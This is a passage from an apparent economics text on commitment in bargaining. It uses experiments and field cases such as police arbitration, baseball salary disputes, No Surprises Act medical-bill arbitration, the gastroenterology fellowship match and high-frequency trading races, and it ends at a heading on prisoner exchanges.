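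*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that subjects who could communicate before submitting offers captured more of the gains than they would in any equilibrium. The effect was strongest when they spoke face to face. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman) also compared face-to-face conversation, written messages and no communication before simultaneous offers.

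Valley and colleagues attribute the improvement to pairs who settled on a single price that reflected both sides' values. A buyer with a value of 0.8 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 miss a worthwhile trade in the linear equilibrium, but if they truthfully tell each other those figures, both can submit a price of 0.70.

But the seller could do better by claiming that her cost is 0.75, and the buyer is likewise tempted to understate his value. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof also covers procedures that include conversation, so the subjects who beat the theoretical limit must have been more candid or more trusting than self-interest required. That candor or trust produced the extra gains, while sealed offers let the subjects act on a shared price without either having to commit first.

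### Conditional pledges

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a conditional commitment in which each group member pledges to contribute to a common project if at least a stated number of people contribute in total. *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* (Reischmann, 2015) describes an experiment with 195 subjects at Heidelberg University.

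Subjects played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone had 10 points to keep or invest, and each investment gave 6 points to every member who benefited from the project. If all five benefited and invested, each got 30 points, compared with 10 if nobody invested. But a member who benefited and kept her points while the other four invested got 34.

In some groups, members could only choose whether to invest. In the others, each member could refuse, invest unconditionally or invest only if at least one, two, three or four others did. A computer then selected the largest number of investors that satisfied everyone's conditions. For example, if three members each required at least one other investor and two refused, those three invested. If the three had each required at least three others, nobody would have invested.

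The computer's rule resolves pledges that depend on each other. If all five members pledge to invest only if the other four do, their pledges are consistent both with everyone investing and with nobody investing. In that case, the computer has everyone invest. A member who refuses would stop everyone from investing and get 10 points instead of 30, so refusing is no longer tempting.

Reischmann ran the experiment under two conditions. In one, everyone knew that all five members benefited from the project. In the other, each member had a 20 per cent chance of not benefiting, and only that member knew whether they did. The table gives the share of benefiting members who invested during the last ten rounds.

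| | Conditional pledges | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits and knows it | 93% | 60% |
| Some may not benefit, and only they know | 81% | 53% |

Investment began at similar levels under the two procedures when everyone benefited. It declined under the simple choice, as it usually does in such experiments, but not under conditional pledges. By the last four rounds, every group that used conditional pledges and knew that everyone benefited had at least four investors.

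Groups with private information did less well. Some members tried to free-ride near the end, and their refusals broke the conditions in other members' pledges. Investment then collapsed even more sharply than it did at the end under the simple choice. Pledges that require nearly everyone's participation discourage refusal, but one mistake can undo the whole arrangement.

The pledges also leave some advantage to refusing first. If one member always refuses, the other four can still do well by each pledging to invest if only three others do. The refuser then gets 34 points and the others get 24. Reischmann counts this outcome as efficient because nobody could gain without someone else losing. Like the households that refuse to pledge for a flood wall, a member who can bind herself to refuse may get the others to contribute without her.

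Reischmann and Oechssler prove that groups will settle on efficient outcomes if two conditions hold. Members must keep making choices that leave them at least as well off, given what the others are doing, and they must avoid pledges that others could exploit to leave them worse off. In the experiment, over 90 per cent of choices met the first condition, but only about half met both. Even so, 14 of the 20 groups using conditional pledges had settled on a stable outcome by the end, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. The theory therefore predicted the groups' final outcomes better than it predicted their members' choices.

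Investing cost a member 4 points (ten euro cents) after her own return from the project. The computer collected every investment, so nobody could make a pledge and then refuse to pay. The experiment therefore tested whether people will make conditional pledges, but not whether they would keep them.

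## Field data on final-offer arbitration: public employees, baseball and medical bills

Police unions, baseball players and doctors have used final-offer arbitration with their incomes at stake, unlike the students in the experiments. Their records differ widely. Baseball clubs and players settle most of their cases, while American doctors, hospitals and insurers filed more than 2.5 million disputes in 2025.

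### Police pay in New Jersey

Police officers in New Jersey may not strike. A 1977 state law sent their unresolved pay disputes to final-offer arbitration unless the union and the town agreed on another procedure, and some chose conventional arbitration. In *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (1984), Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom studied the early awards and found that unions had won about two-thirds of the final-offer cases.

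The win rate also depends on where the two sides place their offers, so that result doesn't necessarily show bias. In the earlier example, offers of 87.5 and 112.5 each won half the time, for an average award of 100. If a more cautious union asked for only 104 while the employer still offered 87.5, the midpoint would fall to 95.75, and the union would win about 66 per cent of cases before the same neutral arbitrator. But the average award would fall to 98.5.

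Ashenfelter and Bloom could test this explanation because arbitrators in the same state also decided conventional cases, in which they set the award themselves rather than choosing one side's offer. Decisions under the two procedures were consistent with a single standard. Ashenfelter and Bloom concluded that unions probably won more often because they made more modest offers. Either they feared losing or they had a more conservative view of what arbitrators would allow. The comparison is imperfect because the unions and employers that chose conventional arbitration may have had different kinds of disputes.

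An even win rate would not prove that arbitrators are neutral either. If they openly favoured unions, both sides would raise their offers, and in theory each would still win half the time, so the bias would show up in the size of the awards.

*Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Alexandre Mas, 2006) compares New Jersey towns where the police had won in arbitration with towns where they had lost. Police cleared about 12 per cent more crimes per head in the months after a win than after a loss. After losses, arrest rates and average sentences fell and reported crime rose, relative to towns where the police had won. The decline in police performance was larger when the award fell further short of the union's demand.

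An arbitrator can set the wage but can't control how hard people work. Final-offer arbitration may make this problem worse, because one side always has to accept the other's offer. If the offers are 87.5 and 112.5, a losing union gets 25 less than it asked for, whereas a compromise at 100 would give it 12.5 less. Mas did not compare the two procedures, so his results don't show whether compromise awards would have prevented the decline.

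### Baseball salaries

Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for individual salaries since 1974. A player normally qualifies after three years of major-league service and can leave as a free agent after six. According to Fox Sports' *MLB Players Propose Expanded Free Agency and Higher Minimum Pay* (2026), 22 per cent of players with between two and three years of service also qualify.

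The player and his club exchange salary figures in January. If they haven't settled by their hearing, usually in February, a panel of three arbitrators chooses between the two figures. In 2026, the pitcher Tarik Skubal asked for $32 million and the Detroit Tigers offered $19 million. The panel only had to decide whether he was worth more than the midpoint, $25.5 million, and it awarded him the $32 million.

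Few baseball salary cases reach an arbitrator's decision. In 2023, well over 150 players were eligible for arbitration, 33 exchanged figures with their clubs, and 19 went to a decision. The clubs won 13 of those. Roughly nine in ten eligible players therefore agreed to a contract without an award, most of them before they had to name a figure.

Both sides can predict the award fairly well. The panel compares the player's record with those of similar players whose salaries are known, and it is not allowed to consider whether the club can afford him. Because both sides see the same salaries, they are less prone to the optimism that seems to have kept Dickinson's students from settling. A hearing is also unpleasant, because the club has to argue that its own player is worth less than he thinks. Corbin Burnes, a Milwaukee pitcher who lost in 2023, said the process had hurt his relationship with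 the club.

Many clubs follow a policy known as "file and trial", which commits them not to negotiate a one-year contract once the two sides have exchanged figures. The player has to settle before the exchange or risk a hearing. The policy moves the pressure to settle to an earlier date, but it also rules out later talks. In experiments by Dorobiala and colleagues, later talks produced fewer disputes than early ones.

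### The lockout of 2026

Baseball's collective agreement sent players' salaries to arbitrators but apparently had no binding procedure for its own renewal. It expired at 11:59 p.m. on 1 December 2026. Feinsand (2026), in *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout*, reported that the league locked out its players at 12:01 a.m. with no further meetings planned.

The owners wanted a salary cap, a limit on each team's total payroll. Players had vowed never to accept one, and baseball's commissioner, Rob Manfred, had said he couldn't envision the owners agreeing to a deal without one, according to WSB Radio's *With MLB sticking by salary cap* (2026). These public positions were incompatible, and no arbitrator would choose between them if neither side gave way.

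The lockout applied economic pressure in place of an arbitrator. Manfred described it as a step "designed to motivate the parties to move towards each other" (CityNews, *MLB says it is locking out players, advancing labor fight*, 2026). Such pressure can take a long time to work. After the previous agreement expired in December 2021, the two sides didn't bargain intensively until late February, when they were about to lose regular-season games and the income from them. They reached agreement on the 99th day of that earlier lockout (Associated Press, *MLB proposes limiting most free agent contracts to 5 years*, 2026).

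Salary arbitration was not the main dispute. In May 2026 the union proposed doubling the share of players who qualify early, to 44 per cent, and requiring clubs to offer every eligible player at least $3 million. The owners' June plan would have left the system unchanged, according to FanSided's *MLB owners prove yet again they care more about a buck* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the owners. By November, the owners had accepted earlier free agency for some players aged 30 or over. Such a player would go to salary arbitration instead if he rejected a qualifying offer (a one-year contract on set terms) from his club, according to Fox Sports' *MLB Proposes Delaying Salary Cap Start Until 2028 In Talks With Players* (2026).

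A week before the lockout, the owners also offered a 5 per cent signing bonus to players in arbitration who reached agreements with their clubs. The league would pay the bonus from central funds, so a player who settled for $10 million would get an extra $500,000 at no direct cost to his club. This would make a settlement easier to reach. The union objected that all the owners' offers still depended on accepting the cap.

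Baseball therefore had a default outcome for a disagreement over one pitcher's pay but none for a disagreement over all players' pay. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two kinds of disagreement differ in other ways. An arbitrator can compare one salary with hundreds of others, but baseball has no earlier salary cap to compare with a proposed one. Both sides may also have preferred a stoppage to letting an outsider redesign their industry.

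### Medical bills under the No Surprises Act

Patients in the United States used to receive large bills when a doctor who had no contract with their insurer treated them, often in an emergency. The No Surprises Act of 2020 bans most such bills. The patient pays only what they would have paid for care inside the insurer's network, and the insurer and the provider (a doctor, hospital or air-ambulance company) must agree on the rest.

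The insurer first pays or refuses to pay. The two sides then have 30 business days to negotiate, after which either may start arbitration, as National Law Review's *No Surprises Act Enters a New Phase* (2026) explains. The side that files proposes a private arbitration firm certified by the government, and each side submits its price.

The firm must consider the qualifying payment amount, which is the insurer's median in-network rate for the service in 2019, adjusted for inflation. It must also consider other circumstances, such as the doctor's training and experience. The loser pays the firm's fee. If one side submits no offer or doesn't pay its fees, the other wins by default. After an award, the side that filed must wait 90 days before bringing a similar dispute against the same opponent.

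Officials expected about 22,000 disputes a year under the No Surprises Act because they thought most disagreements would be settled by negotiation, according to Jack Hoadley and Kennah Watts of Georgetown University in *The Substantial Costs Of The No Surprises Act Arbitration Process* (2025). In 2025 there were about 2.56 million, or 115 times as many, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) in its *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* (2026). Providers started over 99 per cent of the disputes in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service in *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025).

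These are still a small share of all the bills the law covers. Hoadley and Watts (2026), in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs To More Than $22.4 Billion*, cite insurance-industry figures suggesting that providers accept 76 per cent of initial payments and that negotiation may resolve another 18 per cent, leaving 6 per cent for arbitration. The public data can't confirm these figures, and a provider may accept a payment without thinking it fair.

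### Who wins, and how much

Providers won about 85 per cent of the awards in the second half of 2025. CMS counted 17 per cent of the awards as defaults. Providers won 90 per cent of those and 84 per cent of the rest, so defaults do not explain their high overall win rate.

The winning price exceeded the benchmark in 87 per cent of awards. Hoadley and Watts found that in 2025 the median award was 445 per cent of the benchmark when providers won and 105 per cent when insurers won. Awards to winning providers varied greatly by specialty, and most of the large awards had grown quickly.

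| Median award to winning providers, as a share of the benchmark | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | 235% | 280% | 315% |
| Radiology | 409% | 559% | 468% |
| Surgery | 712% | 1,009% | 1,355% |
| Neurology and neuromuscular procedures | 974% | 1,464% | 2,450% |

Some of the highest awards relative to the benchmark are for cheap services. Among contested neurology awards in 2024 that exceeded 30 times the benchmark, the Congressional Research Service found a median benchmark of $76. Even so, surgery awards totalled $3.8 billion from 2023 to 2025, although surgery made up only about 5 per cent of disputed items. Radiology made up about 23 per cent of items, and its awards totalled $1.03 billion.

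Results also vary by arbitration firm. In the last quarter of 2025, Island Peer Review Organization ruled for providers in 99.4 per cent of its cases, with a median award of 601 per cent of the benchmark, while Medical Evaluators of Texas ruled for them in 54.5 per cent, with a median of 159 per cent. Hoadley and Watts found that the firms most favourable to providers received the most cases. They suggest that providers choose generous firms, and that firms have a reason to be generous because they earn a fee for each eligible dispute. But the firms may also receive different kinds of case, and providers with high demands may seek out certain firms. Some arbitration firms attribute high awards to insurers' defaults and incomplete submissions.

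A few organisations file most of the disputes. Hoadley and Watts counted individual services and found that three organisations filed 77 per cent of those resolved in 2025: Radiology Partners, a national radiology group; HaloMD, which files for providers; and TeamHealth, a medical staffing group. CMS counted disputes when they were filed, treating a batch of services as one dispute. By that count, the top three in the second half of the year were HaloMD, TeamHealth and SCP Health, another staffing group, with 38 per cent between them. Counting individual services gives more weight to organisations that file in large batches.

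### What it costs

Hoadley and Watts estimate that the system cost $22.4 billion from 2022 to 2025, with $16.6 billion of that in 2025. The total includes $15.6 billion from awards exceeding the benchmark, $2.7 billion in fees, and $4.2 billion for the parties' own administrative work.

The administrative figure is the least certain. It is the number of disputes multiplied by $857, an amount officials estimated before the system opened, and large filers may spend much less. The main figure depends on treating the benchmark as the right price. If the right price were twice the benchmark, the 2025 total would fall by about $2.3 billion but still exceed $14 billion. The estimate also leaves out any effect of the law on ordinary contracts between insurers and providers, so it does not measure the law's overall effect on health spending. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded the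 work, and specialty providers have disputed its results, according to Healthcare Dive's *Surprise Billing*.

The Employee Benefit Research Institute estimated a lower figure, with awards adding $8.39 billion to what employers' health plans owed for 2025, or about 63 cents for every $100 of their costs (Atta 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). This estimate covers a narrower group of plans and leaves out the administrative work. Insurers have claimed larger effects. A UnitedHealthcare official told investors or customers that premium expenses increased by 2 to 6 per cent. The company has an interest in making this claim when it seeks changes to the law.

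### Low offers or cheap filing

Providers say they win because insurers offer too little. In the second half of 2025 the median initial payment was about 90 per cent of the benchmark, and in 2024 roughly half of insurers' arbitration offers were at or below the benchmark. An insurer that always offers the benchmark lets the provider ask for much more and still win. Suppose an arbitrator thinks a service is worth 250 per cent of the benchmark and picks the closer offer. If the insurer offers 100 per cent, the provider wins with any request below 400 per cent. If the insurer offers 200 per cent, the provider has to ask for less than 300 per cent.

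The benchmark may be too low, since insurers calculate it from their own contracts. Mondaq's *No Surprises Act* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that officials were wrong to let insurers include rates for services a provider never performs and leave out bonus payments. Both practices can change the median. Courts have also been sceptical of insurers' lawsuits accusing HaloMD of abusing the system. A federal judge in Georgia, dismissing one of them, found it plausible that the insurer had "a consistent practice of submitting lowball offers", according to HFMA's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often* (2026). The judge inferred this from the insurer's own complaint, without a trial, and some of the rulings are under appeal.

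Providers who win also have trouble collecting. The same appeals court held in 2025 that they can't sue the insurer to enforce an award and must instead complain to regulators. The ruling covers Texas, where parties filed more disputes than in any other state. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the ruling might affect whether insurers take part.

Critics answer that the rules make it too easy to file and set no effective limit on awards. In June 2026 the government cut the administrative fee for each side from $115 to $15. Only the loser bears the arbitration firm's fee, which is $425 to $800 for a single dispute. In *New data, same problem*, Mansell (2026) blames the system's high costs on excessive awards and growing administrative expense. Arbitration firms found about 19 per cent of disputes ineligible in the second half of 2025, after insurers had spent time responding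 to them.

The law lists the benchmark as one of several factors, and Texas doctors have won court rulings against giving it central importance. Providers often base their requests on what the same insurer paid them in the past, or on their contracts with other insurers. Hoadley and Watts found no sign of a ceiling on the requests that arbitrators would accept. A tenth of winning providers' awards were at least about 12 times the benchmark in 2024, and at least about 18 times in 2025.

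Each explanation fits part of the record. Low offers from insurers can account for providers' high win rate, even if arbitrators are neutral, but not for why surgery and neurology awards rose so fast while insurers' winning offers stayed close to the benchmark. Cheap filing can explain the number of disputes, but not why arbitrators choose the provider's price in 84 per cent of contested cases. Weak anchoring and the differences between firms better explain the growth in awards, although nobody outside the firms can yet see how they reach their decisions.

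New rules may help separate these causes. Since November 2026, the government has applied new limits on which services a provider can combine in one dispute, and it is introducing an online system to improve the process (Legal 500, *Important Federal IDR Operational Updates Continue To Be Implemented This Month*, 2026). If the number of disputes keeps rising after officials screen out more ineligible claims, poor screening can't be the main cause.

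### When the procedure leads to settlement

Even with low offers and cheap filing, both sides should want to avoid the arbitrator's fee. Suppose an insurer has paid the benchmark of $200, the provider asks for $890, and both think she has an 85 per cent chance of winning. If the arbitration firm charges $425, she expects to gain about $587 from an award and pay about $79 in fees. The insurer expects to lose the same $587 and pay about $376 in fees. Both would expect to do better by settling for any payment between $508 and $963 on top of the $200.

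But the insurer has other bills to consider. If six claims in every hundred go to arbitration and each arbitration costs the insurer $963, the average is about $58 per claim. Raising every payment by more than that would cost more than continuing to pay the benchmark, even if it ended all the disputes. A generous settlement may also encourage other providers to file, or serve as evidence of a fair price in a later case. And where an insurer only administers an employer's plan, the employer pays the award.

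Arbitration is more worthwhile for providers that file many claims. A small practice that spends several hundred dollars preparing this dispute would gain little from it. A large filer can automate the work and combine similar services under one fee, which may be why a few organisations dominate the system while many small practices stay out.

Baseball has few cases, each worth a great deal to the player, who must keep working for the club he argues against. The league and the union choose the arbitrators jointly, so an arbitrator who regularly favoured one side would risk losing work. Ashenfelter made a similar argument about New Jersey, where arbitrators had to stay acceptable to both unions and towns. In the medical system, by contrast, an arbitration firm that is popular with the side that files can attract more cases.

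On this evidence, final-offer arbitration encourages settlement when both sides expect similar awards and each has something important to lose from a hearing. It attracts disputes when one side expects to win repeatedly, has a say in choosing the arbitrator, and can spread the cost of filing over thousands of cases. Either side can still commit to a position beforehand, even though the arbitrator can impose an outcome. Baseball clubs refuse to negotiate after filing, and insurers hold to the benchmark, because holding firm may help them in later cases even if they lose the current one.

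## Field data on timing races: medical hiring and stock exchanges

In some markets, researchers can measure the race to move first using dates or clock times. American hospitals once hired medical students two years before they graduated, and trading firms in London beat each other by a few millionths of a second. Most American hospitals and new doctors now submit ranked lists to a central office instead of racing. Economists have proposed a similar remedy for stock exchanges, but few exchanges have adopted it.

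### Offers that came ever earlier

A hospital that makes its offers slightly before its rivals can hire a good student while she has no alternative. The rivals then have to make their offers earlier the following year. Economists call this unravelling. *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) describes such timing problems in several dozen markets, including those for young lawyers, Japanese university graduates and college football's post-season games. By 1944, American medical students were arranging their first hospital jobs two years before graduation, when hospitals had little evidence of how good the students would be.

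In 1945, medical schools began withholding information about students until an agreed date, and hiring moved back to the final year. Hospitals then competed by shortening the time students had to answer, because a hospital that waited for its first choice to decline might lose its second choice to another hospital. The rules gave students ten days in 1945. By 1949, hospitals considered even twelve hours too long, and the rules set no minimum. Economists call an offer that expires almost immediately an exploding offer.

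Federal judges had the same trouble when they hired law students as clerks. In 1990, judges in most of the appeals circuits agreed to make no offers before noon on 1 May and to leave each offer open for an hour. In the District of Columbia, nearly all the hiring was over by 12:15. Some judges had called students before noon, and those who gave students time to think lost candidates to other judges. The common date shortened the race to a few minutes but did not end it.

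Judge Alex Kozinski opposed a common date because early offers helped judges in less prestigious or more remote courts compete for the best students.

### How a match works

In 1952, American hospitals and medical students adopted a voluntary clearinghouse, known as a match. They still arrange their own interviews, and then each side sends the clearinghouse a ranked list. The clearinghouse combines the lists using deferred acceptance, a procedure David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962.

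Suppose three applicants, Ann, Bob and Cara, are seeking jobs at three hospitals, City, Hill and Lake, which have one job each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | City | Hill | Lake |
| Bob | City | Lake | Hill |
| Cara | Hill | City | Lake |
| City | Cara | Bob | Ann |
| Hill | Ann | Cara | Bob |
| Lake | Ann | Bob | Cara |

In the version where applicants propose, the computer works through the lists as follows:

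1. Ann and Bob apply to City, and Cara applies to Hill. City provisionally keeps Bob and rejects Ann. Hill keeps Cara.
2. Ann applies to her second choice, Hill. Hill prefers her to Cara, so it keeps Ann and rejects Cara.
3. Cara applies to City. City prefers her to Bob, so it keeps Cara and rejects Bob.
4. Bob applies to Lake, which has nobody and keeps him. No applicant is left without a place, so the provisional choices become final.

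Ann goes to Hill, Bob to Lake and Cara to City. Bob reached City two rounds before Cara, but this gave him no advantage, because City did not have to commit to anyone until the end. Ann also lost nothing by listing City first. In a simple market like this one, no applicant can do better by misstating her preferences.

Now suppose Lake makes Ann an exploding offer before the match. She doesn't know whether she will get anything better, so she accepts. The match then sends Bob to City and Cara to Hill. By moving first, Lake gets its first choice instead of its second. Ann gets her last choice, and City and Hill each lose their first choice.

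Ann and Hill would both rather have each other than what they got. A result is stable if no such pair exists, and deferred acceptance always produces a stable result for the lists it receives. Stability affects timing because an applicant and a hospital that want each other but expect the match not to pair them have a reason to make their own deal beforehand.

The British health service provided a natural test in the late 1960s, when its regions each designed their own match for new doctors. Roth and Xing report that the stable procedures in Edinburgh and Cardiff ended the race to hire ever earlier, while unstable ones in Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield failed.

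Niederle and Roth (2007), in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement, Wages, and Hiring*, explain what was wrong with the Birmingham and Newcastle rule. It multiplied the ranks that a hospital and a student gave each other and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. If a hospital and a student ranked each other fourth, their product was 16. Another student who ranked the hospital first, but whom the hospital ranked fifteenth, had a product of 15 and got the job. The hospital could avoid this by agreeing privately with the student it preferred that each would list only the other. By the time the regions abandoned their unstable matches, hospitals and students were arranging up to 80 per cent of jobs in advance.

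The regions also differed in other ways, and two small unstable matches, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, survived. But when John Kagel and Alvin Roth later compared the Edinburgh and Newcastle rules in otherwise identical laboratory markets, only the Edinburgh rule stopped early hiring.

### The gastroenterology match collapses

Even a stable match can fail if participants expect others to leave it. In the United States, doctors train in gastroenterology, the treatment of digestive diseases, through jobs called fellowships. A match filled most of these jobs from 1986 until the late 1990s. Niederle and Roth give figures for its collapse.

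| Year | Positions advertised in the match | Withdrawn before it ran | Positions remaining | Applicants per remaining position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 351 | 4% | 337 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 313 | 5% | 298 | 0.9 |
| 1997 | 254 | 16% | 213 | 1.1 |
| 1998 | 178 | 44% | 99 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 35 | 60% | 14 | not reported |

In 1996, the profession was cutting the number of fellowships and had just made a third year of training compulsory. The number of applicants fell even faster than the number of positions, and a quarter of the positions in the match went unfilled. Programmes began hiring before the match. Applicants soon outnumbered positions again, but programmes kept leaving the match because a programme that waited could lose the best candidates to rivals that hired earlier.

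A shortage of applicants doesn't usually destroy a match. The match for infectious-disease fellowships has run for years with fewer applicants than positions. McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2005) tested different kinds of shortage in the laboratory. When both sides knew that applicants were scarce, employers made early offers, but applicants often turned them down and waited. When only the employers knew, applicants accepted the early offers and the match collapsed. McKinney and colleagues concluded that the real match failed when applicants could no longer tell when to reject an early offer.

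After the match collapsed, interviews moved earlier every year. In January 2005, Niederle and Roth surveyed the 154 eligible programmes with the gastroenterologist Deborah Proctor, and 64 replied. About a fifth of those said that no candidate had taken more than an hour to answer an offer. The share of programmes with offers outstanding was below 60 per cent on every day, so candidates could seldom compare many offers. The share of doctors who moved to a different hospital from the one where they had already trained was also about 10 percentage points lower than in the last six years of the match.

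Former residents argued in a 2002 lawsuit that medical matches kept pay down. Niederle and Roth compared 1,148 fellowship programmes and found that specialties with a match paid no less than those without one. Congress protected medical matches from such lawsuits in 2004.

### Letting applicants change their minds

Of the 60 programme directors who answered the question in the 2005 survey, 50 said a match would be better if most programmes took part. But they were afraid to wait while others hired. Several wrote to Proctor every day, wanting to be sure that "MY competition is in the match and that they don't cheat".

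Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, tested two ways of making it safe to wait. In each of their laboratory markets, five firms of different quality competed for six applicants, and a matched pair each earned the product of their two qualities. The firms learned about the applicants in three steps, so early hiring meant hiring on poor information. Each group of Harvard Business School students played 20 markets under one of three rules:

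- Firms could make exploding offers, and acceptances were binding.
- Firms had to leave every offer open until the end.
- Firms could make exploding offers, but an applicant who had accepted one could switch to a better offer for a small fee.

At first, hiring began early under all three rules, and in the last five markets it still did when exploding offers were binding. In 71 per cent of those markets, at least one firm hired someone after only the first of the three pieces of information, and there was no market in which all the firms waited for the third. All the firms waited in 77 per cent of markets when offers stayed open, and in 60 per cent when applicants could switch.

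In Dutta's bargaining model, parties are more tempted to commit when they can probably back out later. Here the right to back out belonged to the applicant, so it had the opposite effect. A firm had little to gain from rushing her if she could leave for a better offer.

The best firms lost most from binding early offers. The top firm earned about 15 per cent less than under the other rules, while the second-weakest earned at least a third more. Early hiring may also help some real programmes and hurt others. Niederle and Roth observed in *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Market* that less competitive programmes could use early hiring to keep their own hospital's best doctors, so a match would not benefit everyone.

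The four main gastroenterology societies' *Resolution Regarding Gastroenterology Fellowship Applicants* lets a doctor who has accepted an early offer resign from it and enter the match, provided she does so before ranked lists become final. Its declared aim was "to make it unprofitable for program directors to press applicants to accept early offers". The results of the match are binding on both sides. The societies adapted the rule from American graduate schools, which let students withdraw from early acceptances until 15 April.

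The new match ran in June 2006. *Market Culture* (Niederle and Roth) counts 121 of 154 programmes as participating, while *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match* (Niederle, Proctor and Roth, 2008) gives 112. Both say the match filled 98 per cent of its positions. For jobs starting in 2006, half the programmes had begun interviewing by October 2004. For jobs starting in 2008, that point came in February 2007, about four months later in the hiring cycle. Of the 58 participating programmes that answered a 2007 survey question about early offers, only 5 had made any before that year's match.

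The match was still running in 2026, when 1,247 applicants ranked gastroenterology programmes, according to *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match* (Becker's ASC). The American College of Gastroenterology still asks programmes to give applicants the resolution, and warns that the match depends on all of them continuing to participate.

The resolution worked partly because the match could process all the offers at once. Hospitals had tried requiring open offers in the 1940s, but they did not have time to make enough offers one after another. A right to withdraw also helps only if applicants dare to use it. Law students almost never go back on a promise to a federal judge, and Niederle and Roth doubted that young orthopaedic surgeons could safely break promises to senior ones. Pathology has had similar trouble with early offers and short deadlines. Albert reports that several attempts to standardise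 dates failed, but that a growing number of pathology subspecialties have joined a match since 2023.

### Why stock exchanges reward speed

Trading on most stock exchanges is continuous. A trader can post an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and the exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. A posted offer is a small commitment, because anyone may accept it until the trader cancels it.

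Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at 100 pence. The price of a closely related share then jumps on another exchange, and everyone can see that the firm's share is now worth 104. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while nine rivals send orders to buy at 100. If all ten are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. In the other nine, a rival makes 4 pence at the firm's expense.

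A rival needs only a slightly faster machine to win, not private information. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend more on speed, even though they can't all be fastest. Firms that post offers also protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which costs ordinary investors money. Economists call the rivals' trades latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

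These races are hard to study because ordinary market records show only the winner. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data contained 2.2 billion messages about FTSE 350 shares from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

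Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and all races combined made up about 20 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half a tick, a tick being the smallest step by which a price can change. But there were so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimated their total cost at 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or £5 on every £100,000. They calculated that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading against posted offers by 17 per cent, and that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is the least certain, because it extends results from one exchange in one autumn to markets with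 different rules and machines.

### Frequent batch auctions

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with an auction about every tenth of a second. Traders submit, change or cancel sealed orders during each interval. The exchange then finds the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer, and all trades take place at that price. Budish and colleagues had suggested one-second intervals in a 2013 draft.

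Suppose the price of the related share jumps during an interval. The firm that offered to sell at 100 pence has until the end of the interval to cancel. If its fastest rival can react 10 millionths of a second sooner, that lead matters only when the news arrives so close to the auction that the rival can react in time but the firm can't, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Even if the firm fails to cancel, several rivals now want to buy its share, and they have to compete on price instead of speed. A bid of 101 loses to a bid of 102, and competition pushes the price towards 104, so the firm loses little.

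Budish, Cramton and Shim also expected traders to post larger offers once they no longer had to fear faster rivals. In a letter to American futures regulators, Budish and colleagues argued that this would make brief, sudden crashes less likely.

Many stock exchanges open or close the trading day with an auction, but continuous trading remains the norm in between. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions throughout the day for many years, most recently every five seconds, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second, but the same shares also trade continuously during them, so firms can still race in continuous trading.

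Exchanges have a financial reason to keep the race going. They earn money by selling data and speed rather than from trading fees, according to *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a summary of a talk by Budish from the investment firm a16z crypto. An exchange that made speed less valuable could lose some of that income. Traders may also dislike waiting for an auction if they need to know immediately whether one trade has succeeded before making another. If they move to a continuous exchange, the batch exchange loses business and the race continues.

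### Speed bumps

A speed bump delays messages without collecting them into an auction. The American exchange IEX, which regulators approved in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. During the delay, IEX checks prices on other exchanges and adjusts certain posted orders before a faster trader can exploit them. Delaying everyone equally, without these adjustments, would not change who wins a race. IEX has survived, but it handles only a small share of American stock trading.

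Another kind of speed bump delays only traders who want to accept a posted offer. In the example above, the firm's cancellation would arrive while its rivals' orders were still waiting. Cboe proposed such a delay for one of its American exchanges, but the Securities and Exchange Commission rejected it in February 2020 because Cboe had not shown that it would be fair to traders. Critics of such delays say investors can't rely on an offer if its owner has extra time to withdraw it.

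IEX faced a similar objection to an order type that automatically moves to a less exposed price when the exchange's formula predicts a price change. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued that this would harm investors whose orders were travelling to IEX when the price moved. The commission approved the order type in August 2020, and a federal appeals court rejected Citadel's challenge in July 2022.

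## Case histories of prisoner and hostage exchanges

Two governments that have agreed to exchange prisoners would each rather release theirs second, because the side that goes first can be cheated. As in any fair exchange, they can't remove this risk without outside help. How far they can reduce it depends on who can still withdraw at each stage and what they would lose by withdrawing.

### A bridge in Berlin and an airport in Ankara

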